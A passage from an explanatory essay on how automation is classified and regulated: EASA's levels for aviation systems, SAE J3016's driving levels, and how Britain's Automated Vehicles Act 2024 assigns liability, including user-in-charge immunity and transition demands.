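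The 2024 guidance sets detailed objectives only for levels 1 and 2. It names level 3 so that companies know where a more autonomous system would belong, but doesn't explain how to get one approved.

The ladder's main weakness is that it puts all the early stages near the bottom. A system that removes aircraft it classifies as irrelevant from a controller's screen could count as level 1A, even if the controller has no practical way to notice an omission. The experiment with highlighted conflicts suggests that such omissions are easy to miss. EASA partly addresses this by basing its requirements on the harm a failure could cause as well as on the level, so a company can't avoid strict tests of a critical traffic display by calling it mere assistance.

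The boundary between levels 1B and 2A has a similar weakness. It depends on whether the system carries out the action, so level 1B still treats the crew as having full authority even if they accept every recommendation without checking it.

The levels describe what the crew can do during a flight, not who is held responsible for an accident. European rules make the pilot in command responsible for the safety of the aircraft. At level 2B she would have only partial authority over some of the aircraft's decisions, which could produce a mismatch between authority and responsibility like the one in the cockpit simulations. Either the airline would need to give her time to supervise the system, or the rules would need to move some of the responsibility to someone else.

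### Cars: who watches the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines levels of automated driving in its standard J3016. The April 2021 edition divides the work of driving into two main groups. The first is controlling the car's movement by steering, accelerating and braking, and the second is detecting and responding to objects and events, such as a child running into the road. A third task, which the standard calls fallback, is taking over or bringing the car to a safe stop when the system fails or reaches its limits.

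| Level | Steering and speed | Detecting and responding | Fallback | Where it works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
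| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could reasonably drive |

These groups match the four stages only roughly. Detecting and responding covers all four: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing a response and carrying it out. Steering and speed control are mostly action, but a level 2 car also does some detecting, because it has to detect the lane markings to stay in its lane. "Driver" in the column for detecting and responding means that the driver has to notice and deal with whatever the system misses.

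In military decision support, machines usually do the early work and a person takes the last step. Level 2 reverses this arrangement. The car does most of the visible work while the driver watches for its mistakes, which is hard to do well for long, as Bainbridge argued about monitoring in general.

At level 3 the driver may stop watching the road but must respond when the system asks her to take over or when the car has an obvious fault, such as a burst tyre. Under the standard, the system should keep driving for at least several seconds after it asks. At level 4 the car can reach a safe condition by itself, so a passenger can sleep.

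A level describes how the manufacturer intends to divide the work between the driver and the car, rather than how well the car drives. Two cars with equally few accidents could be at levels 2 and 4 because only the first car's maker requires the driver to supervise. Classifying a car as level 2 can therefore leave the driver with the duty to watch even if the car almost never needs her help. According to the standard, its levels are technical descriptions, and it does not assign legal liability.

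It also leaves out some decisions that affect safety, because the driving task it divides doesn't include choosing a destination, a route or a time to travel. If a fleet operator sends a level 4 taxi out during a flood warning, the table assigns all the driving to the system, even though the operator's decision put the taxi on a flooded road.

### Moving liability off the driver in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns legal responsibility. Its main test is close to the line between SAE levels 2 and 3, although the Act doesn't use those levels. A car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if the car can travel this way safely and legally. The Act's safety principles must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe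 as careful and competent human drivers.

When an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". She cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives, such as going through a red light, but she is still responsible for matters such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts. A company, known as the authorised self-driving entity, must make sure the car continues to meet the test. Regulators can fine the company or suspend its authorisation, and it can commit an offence by withholding safety information.

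The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which the 2024 Act amends, covers compensation separately. When an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims, who don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or whoever else was at fault. It doesn't have to compensate the person in charge if the accident happened only because she carelessly let the car drive itself when it shouldn't have.

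The insurance rules came into force in 2021. The 2024 Act became law that May, but much of it depends on detailed regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

| Situation | Who answers for the driving | Who compensates the victims first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver supervises a level 2 car | The driver, under ordinary driving law | The driver's motor insurer, usually after proof of fault |
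| Authorised car drives itself with a user-in-charge | The authorised company, through regulatory penalties | The car's insurer, without proof of fault |
| User-in-charge has taken over | The user-in-charge, as an ordinary driver | Her insurer, usually after proof of fault |

The Act does not reduce the liability of a driver who is supposed to supervise. The car in the Florida Autopilot case would not have qualified as self-driving, so a British driver in the same position would have had no immunity. The Act addresses one cause of such accidents by making it an offence to market a car as self-driving without authorisation, but a driver who understands that she has to watch can still lose concentration.

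An authorised car may hand over control by issuing a "transition demand", which gives the user-in-charge a limited time to take over. She keeps her immunity until that time runs out. The period must be long enough for her to prepare, and the car must deal safely with the situation if she doesn't respond.

Suppose the period is ten seconds and the car is travelling at 70 miles per hour. It covers about 310 metres while she puts down her book, looks at the road and works out the problem. If she needs 12 seconds to understand an unusual road layout, she becomes legally responsible two seconds before she is ready to drive. The rule gives a court a definite moment when responsibility changes, but whether it is fair to blame her depends on whether people can take over in that time.

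For driverless taxis, the Act requires a licensed operator to oversee each journey. The operator may employ people who help from a control room, for example by telling a stopped car that it may go around a broken-down lorry. J3016 calls this remote assistance, and the car can remain at level 4 because it still does the driving. If the worker watched the car continuously, ready to brake, it would no longer be travelling autonomously under the British test. It would still be travelling autonomously if the worker advised 20 cars and looked at each only when it signalled for help, even though her advice might determine which way it went.
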